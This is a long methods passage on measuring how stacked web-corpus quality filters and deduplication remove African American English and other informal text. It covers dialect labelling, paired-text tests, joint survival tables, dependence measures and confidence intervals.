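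The Olmo 3 pipeline applies length limits first, then deletes lines that have too many digits or contain phrases such as "read more...", and discards any page that has lost nearly all its text. Its five-sentence minimum runs later, on the edited text. The matrix should therefore record which version of the text each test read, and how many lines and words each editing step removed. Running the length and sentence tests both before and after the edits, with the results in separate columns, is also useful. If an analyst later switches off the editing step, they need to rerun every test that follows it.

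Deduplication depends on other documents, so a sample alone can't reproduce it. Suppose a page has one copy elsewhere in the corpus. If a sample of one page in 1,000 includes that page, it has only about a 0.1% chance of also including the copy. The analyst has to find duplicates in the full corpus and add the results to the matrix by document identifier.

The order of deduplication and filtering can matter even for identical texts. Rules that read only the text give exact copies the same verdict, but a URL filter may not. If one of two copies is on a blocked website and deduplication keeps that one, a later URL filter removes the text from the corpus. Running the URL filter first would have kept the other copy. With near-duplicates, order can matter for text rules too, since a longer footer may lift only one copy over the word minimum.

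Pipelines also differ in which copy they keep. Ettinger and colleagues kept an arbitrary copy of exact duplicates but the most recently crawled version of near-duplicates. Weber and colleagues searched for exact duplicates from the newest snapshot to the oldest, using a Bloom filter, a compact test that sometimes flags a document with no copy. They set the rate of such errors to 1%. For each document, the matrix should record an identifier shared by all its copies, the number of copies, which one the pipeline kept, and which collection it searched. An analyst can then count the texts with at least one surviving copy separately from the individual pages that survived.

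### Public sources of scores

RedPajama-V2 is the largest public source of such scores. It covers 84 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2023 in five languages, and Weber and colleagues published 46 quality measures per document instead of filtering by them. Some scores apply to a whole document and others to each line, with the line's start and end positions. For several of the rules in this reference, the scores are enough to reconstruct a verdict:

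| Rule | Stored score | Enough for a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher length | word count | yes |
| Gopher bullets | whether each line starts with a bullet | yes |
| C4 punctuation | whether each line ends in punctuation | yes |
| C4 blocklist | number of blocklist matches | yes |
| Gopher stop words | share of words on a different list | no |
| Gopher duplicate lines | none, only repeated phrases | no |

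The dataset has a serious gap for research on informal or dialectal writing. According to Together AI's *FAQ* (2024), the scores cover only the two parts of the dataset whose vocabulary is closer to Wikipedia's. The tail, which holds about 80 billion of the 113 billion documents, has no scores. Together AI acknowledges that the tail includes good text with a different vocabulary. Informal writing is probably more common there. Anyone who uses only the published scores therefore starts with a sample that a Wikipedia-based test has already filtered. CCNet's language filter and paragraph deduplication also ran before the scoring.

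RedPajama-V2 has also become harder to access. Oumi, which maintains software for training models, has deprecated its loader for the dataset because version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's datasets library dropped support for the script the dataset needs. Users can install an older version of the library or download the files directly, as Together AI's FAQ explains.

The Dolma toolkit, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), lets analysts calculate scores on their own sample. Its "tag" command writes scores for every document, and its "mix" command applies the filters later. AI2's *Data Format* requires score files to match the text files row for row, and document identifiers to stay the same across versions. The built-in taggers include Gopher and C4 rules, several language identifiers, token counts and a random number for sampling. Users can add their own rules in Python. The toolkit's GitHub repository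 links to the documentation.

NeMo Curator also separates scoring from removal. Its "Score" module adds scores without removing anything, and its "Filter" module then applies thresholds to them. An analyst who uses it to build a verdict matrix should run all the "Score" steps before the first "Filter".

### A routine and three checks

This routine builds the matrix for a pipeline with both whole-document tests and editing steps:

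```
for each document in the unfiltered crawl:
    p = sampling rate for the document's stratum
    with probability 1 - p, go to the next document

    row = identifier, stratum, weight 1/p, word and token counts
    text = original text

    for each step in the pipeline, in order:
        if the step edits text:
            text = edited text
            add lines, words and tokens removed to row
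        else:
            add score, verdict and text version to row
            if the test crashes, write "missing", not 0
        continue even if the rule fired

    add duplicate information from the full corpus to row
    save row
```

A crashed test needs its own code because a 0 would count as a pass. For example, a program that calculates average word length by dividing by the number of words will crash on an empty page.

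A quick way to detect early stopping is to count the verdicts in each column. Every column should have one verdict per document, apart from those marked missing. If the counts fall from one rule to the next, the program stopped early. Some programs fill the untested cells with zeros, which hides the drop. No row will then contain more than one 1, which is implausible for a stack that includes both a punctuation rule and a sentence minimum.

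Another check is to rerun the rules in shuffled order on a few thousand documents. The verdicts of whole-document tests shouldn't change. If one does, either the program is stopping early or an earlier step is editing the text, and the recorded text versions should show which.

Finally, the analyst should run the real pipeline on the same documents, with deduplication switched off, and compare the survivors one by one with the rows where no rule fired. Comparing only totals can miss errors, because a wrongly kept document can cancel out a wrongly removed one. A document that the pipeline removes but the matrix keeps points to a missing rule, a different threshold or a test run on the wrong version of the text.

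## Deciding which texts belong to the subgroup

To calculate a subgroup's survival rate from a verdict matrix, someone must first label each row as inside or outside the group. Wrong labels distort both the survival rate and the apparent overlap between rules. Some labels come with the data. For example, a page's address usually shows whether it is a forum thread. Dialect is harder to establish, and researchers have identified it using a dialect classifier, writers' descriptions of themselves, corpora of known origin, and pairs of texts that differ in dialect but not in meaning.

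### A classifier trained on tweets

Many studies of AAE in training data use a classifier from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They used 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million people in the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial and ethnic make-up of the surrounding census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged the percentages of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents across each person's tweets.

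The model learns separate word frequencies for each of these four categories. It treats a tweet as a mixture of the categories, starting from the sender's neighbourhood percentages and adjusting them to fit the tweet's words. The same person can therefore write one tweet with a high AAE score and another with a low one. For new text without a location, the score depends only on the words and is roughly the share of them that the model assigns to its African American category.

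The model ignores word order, so it measures vocabulary rather than grammar. Even on tweets, its highest scores don't identify the texts with the most AAE grammar. Blodgett and colleagues checked the scores against three grammatical constructions of AAE, including habitual *be*, as in "I be tripping". All three became more common as the score rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, and then less common. Blodgett and colleagues suggested that the decline may occur because high-scoring tweets are shorter, averaging 7.1 tokens in the top tenth of the score range compared with 9.4 overall.

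### What annotators found in C4

The classifier does worse on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) asked three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to judge 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out. Three quarters of the texts came from C4 and the rest from pages that C4's blocklist had removed.

| Classifier's AAE score | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAE features |
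|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

A stricter threshold therefore makes the labels worse. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, possibly because a long page of ordinary AAE consists mostly of words that all varieties of English share, which keeps its score moderate, while a list of names has few such words.

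Weighting the rates by the number of documents gives 42.1% for all texts that scored at least 0.5. Even this figure is too high, because annotators were told to count a text if any part of it had AAE features, whether or not they sounded natural. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were social media posts by companies imitating AAE.

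The table also covers only about a fifth of the 280,604 C4 documents for which AAE was the most likely of the four categories, since a category can rank first with a score below 0.5. Dodge and colleagues used the looser criterion, assigning each document to its most likely category, when they found that the blocklist removed 42% of AAE documents and 6.2% of White-aligned ones. They therefore compared texts with different vocabularies, and an unknown share of the documents they counted as AAE were not AAE.

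### How wrong labels change measured survival

Suppose 45% of the texts labelled African American English (AAE) really are AAE, and the stacked filters keep 30% of those and 90% of the mislabelled texts. Measured survival is then 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 90% = 63%, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

In general, let π be the share of labels that are correct, S the true survival rate, u the survival rate of wrongly labelled texts and M the measured rate. Then

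M = πS + (1 − π)u, so S = (M − (1 − π)u) / π.

An analyst could use the second equation to correct the result, but small errors in π or u change the estimate of S a lot. With M at 63%, using 95% for u instead of 90% lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%. Keeping u at 90% but using 40% for π instead of 45% lowers it to 22.5%.

Wrong labels can also make survival look too low. Lists of search terms contain few stop words and little punctuation, so a filter stack may remove most of these lists. If 10% of the wrongly labelled texts survived, measured survival would be 19%.

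A safer correction is to have annotators check samples of both the surviving and the removed texts. In the original example, 1,000 labelled texts divide as follows:

| | Survive | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really AAE | 135 | 315 | 450 |
| Wrongly labelled | 495 | 55 | 550 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Annotators would find that 21% of the survivors and 85% of the removed texts are AAE. Multiplying these shares by 630 and 370 recovers the 135 and 315 AAE texts, which give the true survival rate of 30% without any assumption about u. Annotators who saw only the released corpus would find 21% and underestimate the labeller's accuracy on the unfiltered text. Deas and colleagues found that AAE made up a larger share of the labelled texts that C4's blocklist had removed than of those it had kept.

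This correction applies only to the AAE texts that the classifier found. If the classifier misses AAE in standard spelling, which probably survives more often, the survival estimate will be too low for AAE as a whole. Annotators would have to read many pages to find the missed texts. The classifier labelled only about 0.18% of a RedPajama-V2 sample as AAE, so a thousand random pages might contain only a few examples.

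### False overlap between rules

Mislabelled texts can also make independent rules look dependent, just as pooling informal text with other text did. Suppose 45% of the labelled texts are real AAE, and two rules each pass 55% of those and 95% of the wrongly labelled texts, firing independently within each set. About 30% of the real AAE and 90% of the wrongly labelled texts survive both rules. Across all labelled texts, each rule's pass rate is 0.45 × 55% + 0.55 × 95% = 77%. Multiplying the two pass rates gives 59.3%, but joint survival is 63.3%.

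The gap of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the labels. For two rules that are independent within each set, it equals

π(1 − π)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the rules' pass rates on real AAE and b₁ and b₂ are their pass rates on wrongly labelled texts. With twelve equally strict independent rules that together keep the same 30% and 90%, the gap grows to 7 points. An analyst would conclude that the rules tend to reject the same AAE texts, when they don't.

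The gap can also be negative. A blocklist may reject real AAE more often than lists of search terms, while a stop-word rule may do the opposite. One difference in the formula is then positive and the other negative, so the rules seem to reject different AAE texts. An analyst therefore needs to calculate the overlap term on texts that annotators have checked to test whether multiplying pass rates understates removal.

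### Self-descriptions and authors' identity

Authors sometimes say who they are, so a text can be assigned to a subgroup without guessing from its vocabulary. Lucy and colleagues collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and paired each with one random page from the same site. From the "about" pages, they extracted locations, the occupations and other roles that individuals gave themselves, and whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation. A manual check found that the country labels were 91% accurate.

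These labels describe a website's owner, not the style of a given page, so a publicist's press release on a novelist's site would carry the novelist's label. Owners choose what to mention, and the program could extract no role from 22% of the individuals' pages. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because few "about" pages state them and the risk of error was higher. They kept only pages that a language identifier had scored above 0.5 for English, which may have excluded some AAE.

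Even with accurate labels, the effect of an author's background can be hard to separate from the effect of their subject. Lucy and colleagues found that 29.2% of the websites they placed in Eastern Asia fell into a single topic about products and equipment. If a filter stack removes many of those pages, it may be because they contain product specifications rather than because of the kind of English they use.

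Dodge and colleagues measured the dialect of each document because they consider it infeasible and ethically questionable to infer the author's identity. An inference about race may be wrong, and it may expose something the author chose not to disclose. The argument for dialect labels is that they describe the text rather than its author. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American.

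This reply is sound as long as the conclusions are also about texts. An analyst may report that a stack removes 70% of the pages with AAE features, but not that it removes 70% of what Black authors write, much of which is in standard English. The reply doesn't remove the privacy risk. The classifier learned from the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, so anyone who sees its score next to a username can use it to guess that person's race. The verdict matrix needs an identifier for each document, but the analyst can keep usernames and web addresses in a separate, restricted file. Lucy and colleagues ask users of their own data to publish only aggregate results and to paraphrase any examples.

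### Corpora of known origin

An analyst can avoid both kinds of inference by using text whose speakers are already known. CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, contains transcripts of recorded speech. Its dialect labels are reliable, but transcribers chose the punctuation and spelling, so a punctuation rule mainly tests their conventions. The CORAAL passages that Deas and colleagues used averaged about an eighth the length of web texts that the classifier labelled AAE, so a length rule would remove many of them for a reason unrelated to dialect.

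Blodgett and colleagues' TwitterAAE corpus is closer to informal web writing. It contains 830,000 tweets by users whose language the researchers' classifier rated at least 80% African American-aligned. Since these ratings determined which users were included, the corpus can't serve as an independent check on the classifier.

Survival rates also depend on genre. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on CORAAL transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics, and most filters favoured the transcripts. A survival rate for one of these sources therefore doesn't describe AAE in general.

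### Running the stack on paired texts

Pairs of texts that say the same thing in two dialects separate style from topic. The analyst runs every rule on both versions and counts the four possible outcomes. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Standard version survives | Standard version removed |
|---|---|---|
| AAE version survives | 500 | 20 |
| AAE version removed | 120 | 360 |

The AAE versions survive 52% of the time and the standard versions 62%. The 10-point difference comes from the 140 pairs in which only one version survives. In the 360 pairs where the stack removes both versions, changing the dialect wouldn't save the text. If AAE pages in the original crawl survived 30 points less often than other pages, and the pairs were representative of them, dialect would explain about 10 of those points. The other 20 would come from differences in topic, length or source.

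*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used three sets of paired texts to study why language models perform worse on dialects. ReDial contains reasoning problems in standard English and AAE, and MULTIVALUE contains text that a program rewrote. The third set, ParallelAAVE, comes from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020), for which online workers rewrote 2,019 AAE tweets in standard English. Native AAE speakers then reviewed a sample of 156 pairs and judged that both versions had the same intent in 90% of them.

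Yang also compared the texts' meanings using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The ParallelAAVE pairs had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But standard tweets with some of their characters randomly swapped had a similarity of 0.956 to the originals, so the score doesn't show that a rewrite preserves every detail, and the human judgements are better evidence.

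These tweets average about 21 words, so a 50-word minimum would remove nearly every pair, whatever its dialect. An analyst would have to switch off the length rules or test the other rules one at a time. Groenwold and colleagues also deleted hashtags, which would hide any effect of Gopher's limit on hash signs. They told the workers to replace the n-word but to leave in swear words that weren't specific to AAE. Since C4's blocklist includes a spelling of the n-word, it would match some of the originals but not their rewrites. The analyst has to decide whether to count that as an effect of dialect.

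### Why synthetic rewrites may not resemble web pages

The program behind MULTIVALUE rewrites standard English using rules based on 189 grammatical features from a database that linguists compiled (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-VALUE*). The program applies a feature every time if the dialect requires it, 60% of the time if the feature is moderately common, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

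The program can rewrite a page of any length, but it leaves vocabulary, spelling and punctuation mostly unchanged. These features triggered most of the rules in the missed-bus example. A grammatical change can even help a text pass. *Say It Another Way (2025)*, a study of how paraphrasing affects language models, includes the example of changing "I am at the office" to "I be at the office". The original contains only one word on Gopher's stop-word list, "the", so it fails the minimum of two. The rewrite adds "be", also on the list, and passes.

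Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text may also contain more dialect features than people normally use, and that linguists' spellings of recorded speech may differ from how speakers write. Only one of the people they recruited to check the rewrites spoke urban AAE.

Language models can produce more varied rewrites, but the results depend on the prompt. The prompt in *Say It Another Way* discourages slang, which could reduce the number of blocklist matches. The prompt in *DialectLLM (2026)*, a system for generating dialogue in different dialects, limits the use of a grammatical rule to places where it sounds natural. Native speakers should still check the output for the problems listed in the annotation guidelines of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)*, which include misused features, more features than a real speaker would use, and text that reads like mockery.

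It is better to start with real AAE pages and have native speakers rewrite them in standard English. The survival rate of the originals then describes text that exists on the web, and only the rewritten versions are artificial. Changing grammar, spelling and punctuation in separate steps would also show which of them causes each removal.

### Labels that depend on blocked words

A labeller is circular if it identifies the group by the same features that a rule removes. This is a particular risk with C4's blocklist. The n-word probably raises the classifier's AAE score, which would make texts that contain it more likely to receive the label. The blocklist removes those texts if they use the listed spelling.

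Suppose 200 of 1,000 AAE texts contain a blocked word. The labeller finds 90% of those and 40% of the other 800, or 180 + 320 = 500 texts. The blocklist matches 180 of these 500, so the measured rate is 36%, but the true rate across all 1,000 AAE texts is 20%. Every label is correct, so checking the labelled texts for false positives wouldn't reveal the problem.

The analyst can mask each blocked word with a neutral placeholder before running the labeller, while still running the blocklist on the original text. If the labeller then identifies 40% of the subgroup texts with blocked words and 40% of those without, it labels 80 + 320 = 400 texts, and the blocklist's measured firing rate falls to the correct 20%. The analyst can also run the reverse test, inserting blocked words into texts that the labeller classifies as White-aligned and counting how many change category.

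Masking may not be enough if other words in the text often appear with the blocked ones. A second labeller that uses different evidence gives a stronger test. Deas and colleagues used CGEdit, a program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions such as habitual *be* and multiple negation. They used it to study trends across many texts, not to judge individual ones, so annotators would need to check a sample of its labels. If the blocklist matches 36% of the texts labelled by vocabulary but 20% of those labelled by grammar, the word-based figure is probably inflated. The analyst should compare texts of similar length, because longer ones have more chances to contain both a blocked word and an AAE construction.

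An experiment on Korean dialects shows how large a circular effect can be. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained language models on synthetic dialect text made by a program that inserted regional words, then scored the models' writing by counting a particular set of regional words. Synthetic training text seemed to provide 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect text did when the program could insert those words, and 8.1% when it couldn't. Three measures that didn't use the word list rose by only two or three points.

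Rules about spelling can be circular too. Blodgett and colleagues found that 79.1% of the words their model linked most strongly to its African American category were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58.2% for the white category. The labeller is therefore more likely to select respelled text, which is also more likely to fail a stop-word rule. Masking every respelling would remove much of the evidence for the dialect, so the analyst needs annotators or labels based on grammar. Respelling can also make the blocklist's measured removal rate too low, because some of the words that raise a text's AAE score are swear words with letters replaced by *x*, which may not match any entry on the list.

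## Building and reading a joint survival table

To build a joint survival table, an analyst needs each text's group label and every rule's verdict on it. The table shows how many texts in each group have each firing pattern, which is the exact combination of rules that fire on a text. Three rules have 2³ = 8 possible patterns, from no rule firing to all three.

### A three-rule example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 informal texts and 9,000 formal ones. The stack has a punctuation rule (A), a stop-word rule (B) and a blocklist (C), and all three test the same version of each text. The analyst reads the three verdicts in each row of the verdict matrix as one pattern, so a text with verdicts 1, 1 and 0 counts under "A and B".

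| Rules that fire | Informal texts | Formal texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 8,100 |
| A only | 140 | 360 |
| B only | 60 | 180 |
| C only | 100 | 180 |
| A and B | 120 | 90 |
| A and C | 60 | 45 |
| B and C | 20 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 80 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Joint survival needs only the first row: 420/1,000 = 42.0% for informal texts and 8,100/9,000 = 90.0% for formal ones.

To find a rule's pass rate, the analyst adds up the four rows in which the rule fires. The punctuation rule fires on 140 + 120 + 60 + 80 = 400 informal texts, so its pass rate is 60%. The stop-word rule fires on 280 informal texts and the blocklist on 260. On formal texts, the three rules fire on 531, 315 and 270. Across both groups, they fire on 931, 595 and 530 of the 10,000 texts.

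| | Informal | Formal | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, punctuation (A) | 60.0% | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Pass rate, stop words (B) | 72.0% | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Pass rate, blocklist (C) | 74.0% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| Product of the three | 32.0% | 88.1% | 80.8% |
| Joint survival | 42.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% |

The stacked filters remove 58% of informal texts. Multiplying the filters' pass rates for informal texts predicts 68% removal, while multiplying their corpus-wide pass rates predicts 19%.

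The logarithmic decomposition separates the two errors. For informal texts, the overlap term is log(0.420/0.320) = 0.273 and the rate term is log(0.320/0.808) = −0.927, for a total of −0.654. The rules tend to reject the same informal texts, but this offsets less than a third of the effect of the group's lower pass rates. The punctuation rule contributes −0.413 to the rate term, the stop-word rule −0.267 and the blocklist −0.247.

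### Comparing the two groups

An informal text is 0.420/0.900 = 0.47 times as likely to survive as a formal one. The own-rate products give a ratio of 0.320/0.881 = 0.36, which exaggerates the disadvantage. The pooled-rate product gives every group the same predicted survival, so it can't show any disadvantage.

Comparing removal instead of survival gives a different picture. The stack removes informal texts at 58/10 = 5.8 times the rate of formal ones, and the ratio forecast from the own-rate products is almost the same, at 5.7. The products overstate removal by about a sixth in one group and a fifth in the other, so the errors nearly cancel in the ratio. Because a ratio can look accurate when both removal rates are wrong, an analyst should publish the rates too. Filtering reduces the informal share of the corpus from 10% of documents to 4.9%.

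### Overlap between pairs of rules

The overlap of two rules includes the texts on which the third also fires, so the punctuation and stop-word rules both fire on 120 + 80 = 200 informal texts, or 20%. If the two rules were independent, they would both fire on 40% × 28% = 11.2% of them.

| Pair | Group | Both fire | Expected if independent | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
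| A and B | Informal | 20.0% | 11.2% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| A and B | Formal | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| A and C | Informal | 14.0% | 10.4% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| A and C | Formal | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| B and C | Informal | 10.0% | 7.3% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| B and C | Formal | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Every pair overlaps more strongly in informal text when we measure overlap as a difference, but more strongly in formal text when we measure it as a ratio. Toups and colleagues found the same conflict in a study of facial expression images that ten people had labelled. The excess of shared failures among commercial systems, measured as a difference, grew as the labellers disagreed more about an image, but the ratio was greatest where they mostly agreed.

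The difference is more useful for explaining survival, because the differences, minus the excess of texts that trip all three rules, add up to the error in the own-rate product. For informal texts, the differences total 15.1 points and the three-rule excess is 8.0 − 2.9 = 5.1 points, so joint survival and the own-rate product differ by 10.0 points. The ratio is better for detecting a link between rules that seldom fire. Formal texts trip both the punctuation and stop-word rules almost seven times as often as independence predicts, but this affects little text.

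Another useful figure is the share of texts rejected by one rule that a second rule also rejects. Of the 280 informal texts that fail the stop-word rule, 200 (71%) also fail the punctuation rule. For formal texts, the share is 126 of 315 (40%). The baseline for each share is the punctuation rule's overall rejection rate in that group, which is 40% for informal texts and 5.9% for formal ones.

### Why a low correlation can hide a large overlap

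Analysts often summarise overlap with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which statisticians call phi when both variables are yes-or-no. It divides the covariance by the two variables' standard deviations:

phi = (b − f₁f₂) / √(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)),

where f₁ and f₂ are again the firing rates and b is the overlap. Phi can equal 1 only if the two rules fire on exactly the same texts, which is impossible when one fires more often than the other.

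Suppose one rule fires on 20% of texts and another on 1%, and the common rule fires on every text that the rare one rejects. The overlap is then 1%, the most it can be, but phi is only

(0.01 − 0.002) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.20.

For two rules that each fire on 20% of texts, a phi of 0.20 means that only 36% of the texts that fail one rule also fail the other. The same phi can therefore result from complete containment or a modest overlap.

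Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that phi measures how close two events are to being identical, not how strongly they depend on each other. They recommend two alternatives. Cole's C divides a positive covariance by the largest value that the two firing rates allow:

C = (b − f₁f₂) / (the smaller of f₁ and f₂ − f₁f₂).

C equals 1 in the rare-rule example. When the covariance is negative, C instead divides it by the size of the most negative value possible, so C ranges from −1 to 1. Yule's Q is based on the odds ratio. If the odds of failing one rule are r times as high among texts that fail the other rule as among texts that pass it, then Q = (r − 1)/(r + 1).

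Pohle and colleagues show the difference with a 2018 survey of drug use among young Americans. Most of the phi coefficients between drugs were close to zero, which would suggest using one drug was almost unrelated to using another, while C and Q were mostly high. About 60% of respondents had drunk alcohol and 1% had taken heroin. Phi couldn't exceed about 0.08 at those rates, even if every heroin user had also drunk alcohol.

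C and Q can rank the same two kinds of text differently. For the punctuation and stop-word rules, C is higher in informal text (0.52, against 0.36 in formal text), but Q is higher in formal text (0.86, against 0.73 in informal text). C is the more natural choice for measuring how much of the text removed by a rare rule is also removed by a common one. Phi is still useful for finding near-duplicate rules.

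The limit on phi affects a published analysis of filters. Soldaini and colleagues calculated correlations between Dolma's filters on samples of 20 to 43 million documents, found mostly low values, and concluded that the filters weren't redundant. But their patterns for personal information, such as email addresses, matched only about 0.02% of web documents. The correlation between such a filter and one that matches 20% of documents can't exceed 0.03, even if the second filter matches every document that the first does. A low correlation is therefore not evidence that a very rare filter finds different documents, though it is better evidence when two filters match documents at similar rates.

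### Intervals for survival and for the gap

If the 1,000 informal texts are a random sample from a larger collection, the survival rate of 42% is an estimate. The usual 95% interval for a share S among n independent texts is

S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/n).

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/1,000) = 3.1 points, so the interval runs from 38.9% to 45.1%.

This formula fails for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. If all 25 texts in a small group survive, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if survival were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which the Python library SciPy can calculate, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate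 as equally likely. For the 25 surviving texts, both put the lower limit at about 87%. For the 1,000 informal texts, the Wilson interval is almost the same as the ordinary one.

To test whether multiplying pass rates overstates removal, an analyst needs an interval for the gap between joint survival and the own-rate product. The margins are 3.1 points for joint survival and 2.9 for the product, but they can't be combined as if they came from separate samples. A sample with unusually tidy texts raises both figures, so much of the sampling error cancels in the subtraction. The gap of 10.0 points has a margin of about 1.7, for an interval from 8.3 to 11.8. Even with 100 texts, the margin would be about 5.5 points, still small enough to show that the product overstates removal in this example. Determining whether the product overstates or understates removal can therefore take much less data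 than measuring survival precisely.

An analyst can calculate this interval with a bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the original sample and recalculates the gap for each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but useful for complicated sampling schemes or estimates. The gap between a survival rate and a product of pass rates is one such complicated estimate.

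### Texts from the same website

These intervals assume independent texts. But pages on one forum may share a template, a topic and a set of regular writers, so they often pass or fail together. If the analyst sampled whole websites, 1,000 pages may carry much less information than 1,000 separate draws. *GYROval* (2026), which describes a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish for the loss:

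design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of texts per website and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 if they are no more alike than texts from different websites to 1 if they always share the same fate. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 1,000 informal texts come from 50 websites with 20 texts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so the effective sample size is 345 and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 5.2. Collecting more pages from the same websites would help only a little, because the effective sample size couldn't exceed 50/0.1 = 500 and the margin couldn't fall below 4.3 points.

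The size of this effect varies widely. Miller measured it on language model tests that contain groups of related questions. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, but on another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas written by language models, allowing for groups of six related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the models unchanged.

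The bootstrap can allow for clustering by drawing whole websites instead of single texts:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw websites at random, with replacement,
        until there are as many as in the original sample
    keep every text from each website drawn, with its sampling weight
    recalculate the group's pass rates, their product and joint survival
    save joint survival, and joint survival minus the product

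for each saved list, report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
```

If the analyst used strata, the program should draw websites separately within each stratum. For simple averages such as joint survival, the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides Wilson intervals and a bootstrap that resamples clusters.

Sometimes only a total is recorded, not which text came from which website. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, had only a total for 670 responses to 52 prompts, so it calculated a Wilson interval as if there were 52 observations. The same method with 50 websites and a survival rate of 42% gives an interval from 29% to 56%. This interval is probably too wide, because it treats all the texts from a website as a single observation.

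An analyst needs to resample websites when the pages were sampled by website, or when the result will be applied to websites outside the crawl. If the analyst draws pages one by one at random from a crawl and wants to know only what the stack removes from that crawl, the ordinary interval is correct, however similar the pages on each site are. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that similarity within clusters doesn't by itself call for clustered standard errors, and that the sampling method matters too.

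The method also becomes unreliable with few websites. *GYROval* cites a guideline of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that bootstrap samples can vary greatly in size when clusters differ in size, and that one or two very unusual clusters can cause problems. One large forum could supply half of a dialect sample. An analyst should therefore report the number of websites and the share of texts from the largest one, and repeat the calculation without that website.

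### Sample size for a rare group

If a group makes up 0.1% of a corpus, as AAE might in a general web crawl, an analyst needs to draw about 1,000 documents at random for each text from the group. The table is based on the assumptions that the survival rate is near 42%, the labels are correct and the texts are independent.

| Margin of error | Texts needed from the group | Random documents needed |
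|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 94 | 94,000 |
| 5 points | 375 | 375,000 |
| 3 points | 1,040 | 1.04 million |
| 1 point | 9,360 | 9.4 million |

Running the rules on a million documents takes little compute, so most of the work is finding the group's texts and checking their labels. Sampling more heavily where the group is common reduces this work, but only for part of the group. For example, if half of the group's texts are on forums that make up 1% of the corpus, and one forum page in 20 belongs to the group, then 10,000 forum pages would supply 500 texts. Finding another 500 on the remaining websites would still take about 990,000 pages.

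Undersampling those websites makes the estimate less precise. In the earlier example of weighted sampling, 1,000 AAE pages came from forums and 20 from other sites, and the weighted survival rate was 47%. The 20 pages represent a sixth of the group but contribute more than half of the sampling variance. The margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 3 for a simple random sample of 1,020 pages.

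### When most patterns are empty

A stack of twelve rules has 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns, but 1,000 texts with 420 survivors can fill at most 581 of them, one for the survivors and one for each of the 580 removed texts. Joint survival is still easy to measure because it needs only the number of texts on which no rule fires. The own-rate product needs twelve more numbers, one pass rate per rule. Empty patterns matter only when the analyst wants to explain which combinations of rules cause the overlap.

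One solution is to combine related rules into a bundle that fires if any of its rules fires. Grouping twelve rules into four bundles reduces the number of possible patterns from 4,096 to 16. Bundling doesn't change joint survival, but it changes the own-rate product, which no longer treats rules within a bundle as independent. In the example, a style bundle of the punctuation and stop-word rules fires on 400 + 280 − 200 = 480 informal texts. Multiplying its pass rate by the blocklist's gives 0.52 × 0.74 = 38.5%, compared with 32.0% for the three separate rules. The gap to joint survival falls from 10.0 points to 3.5.

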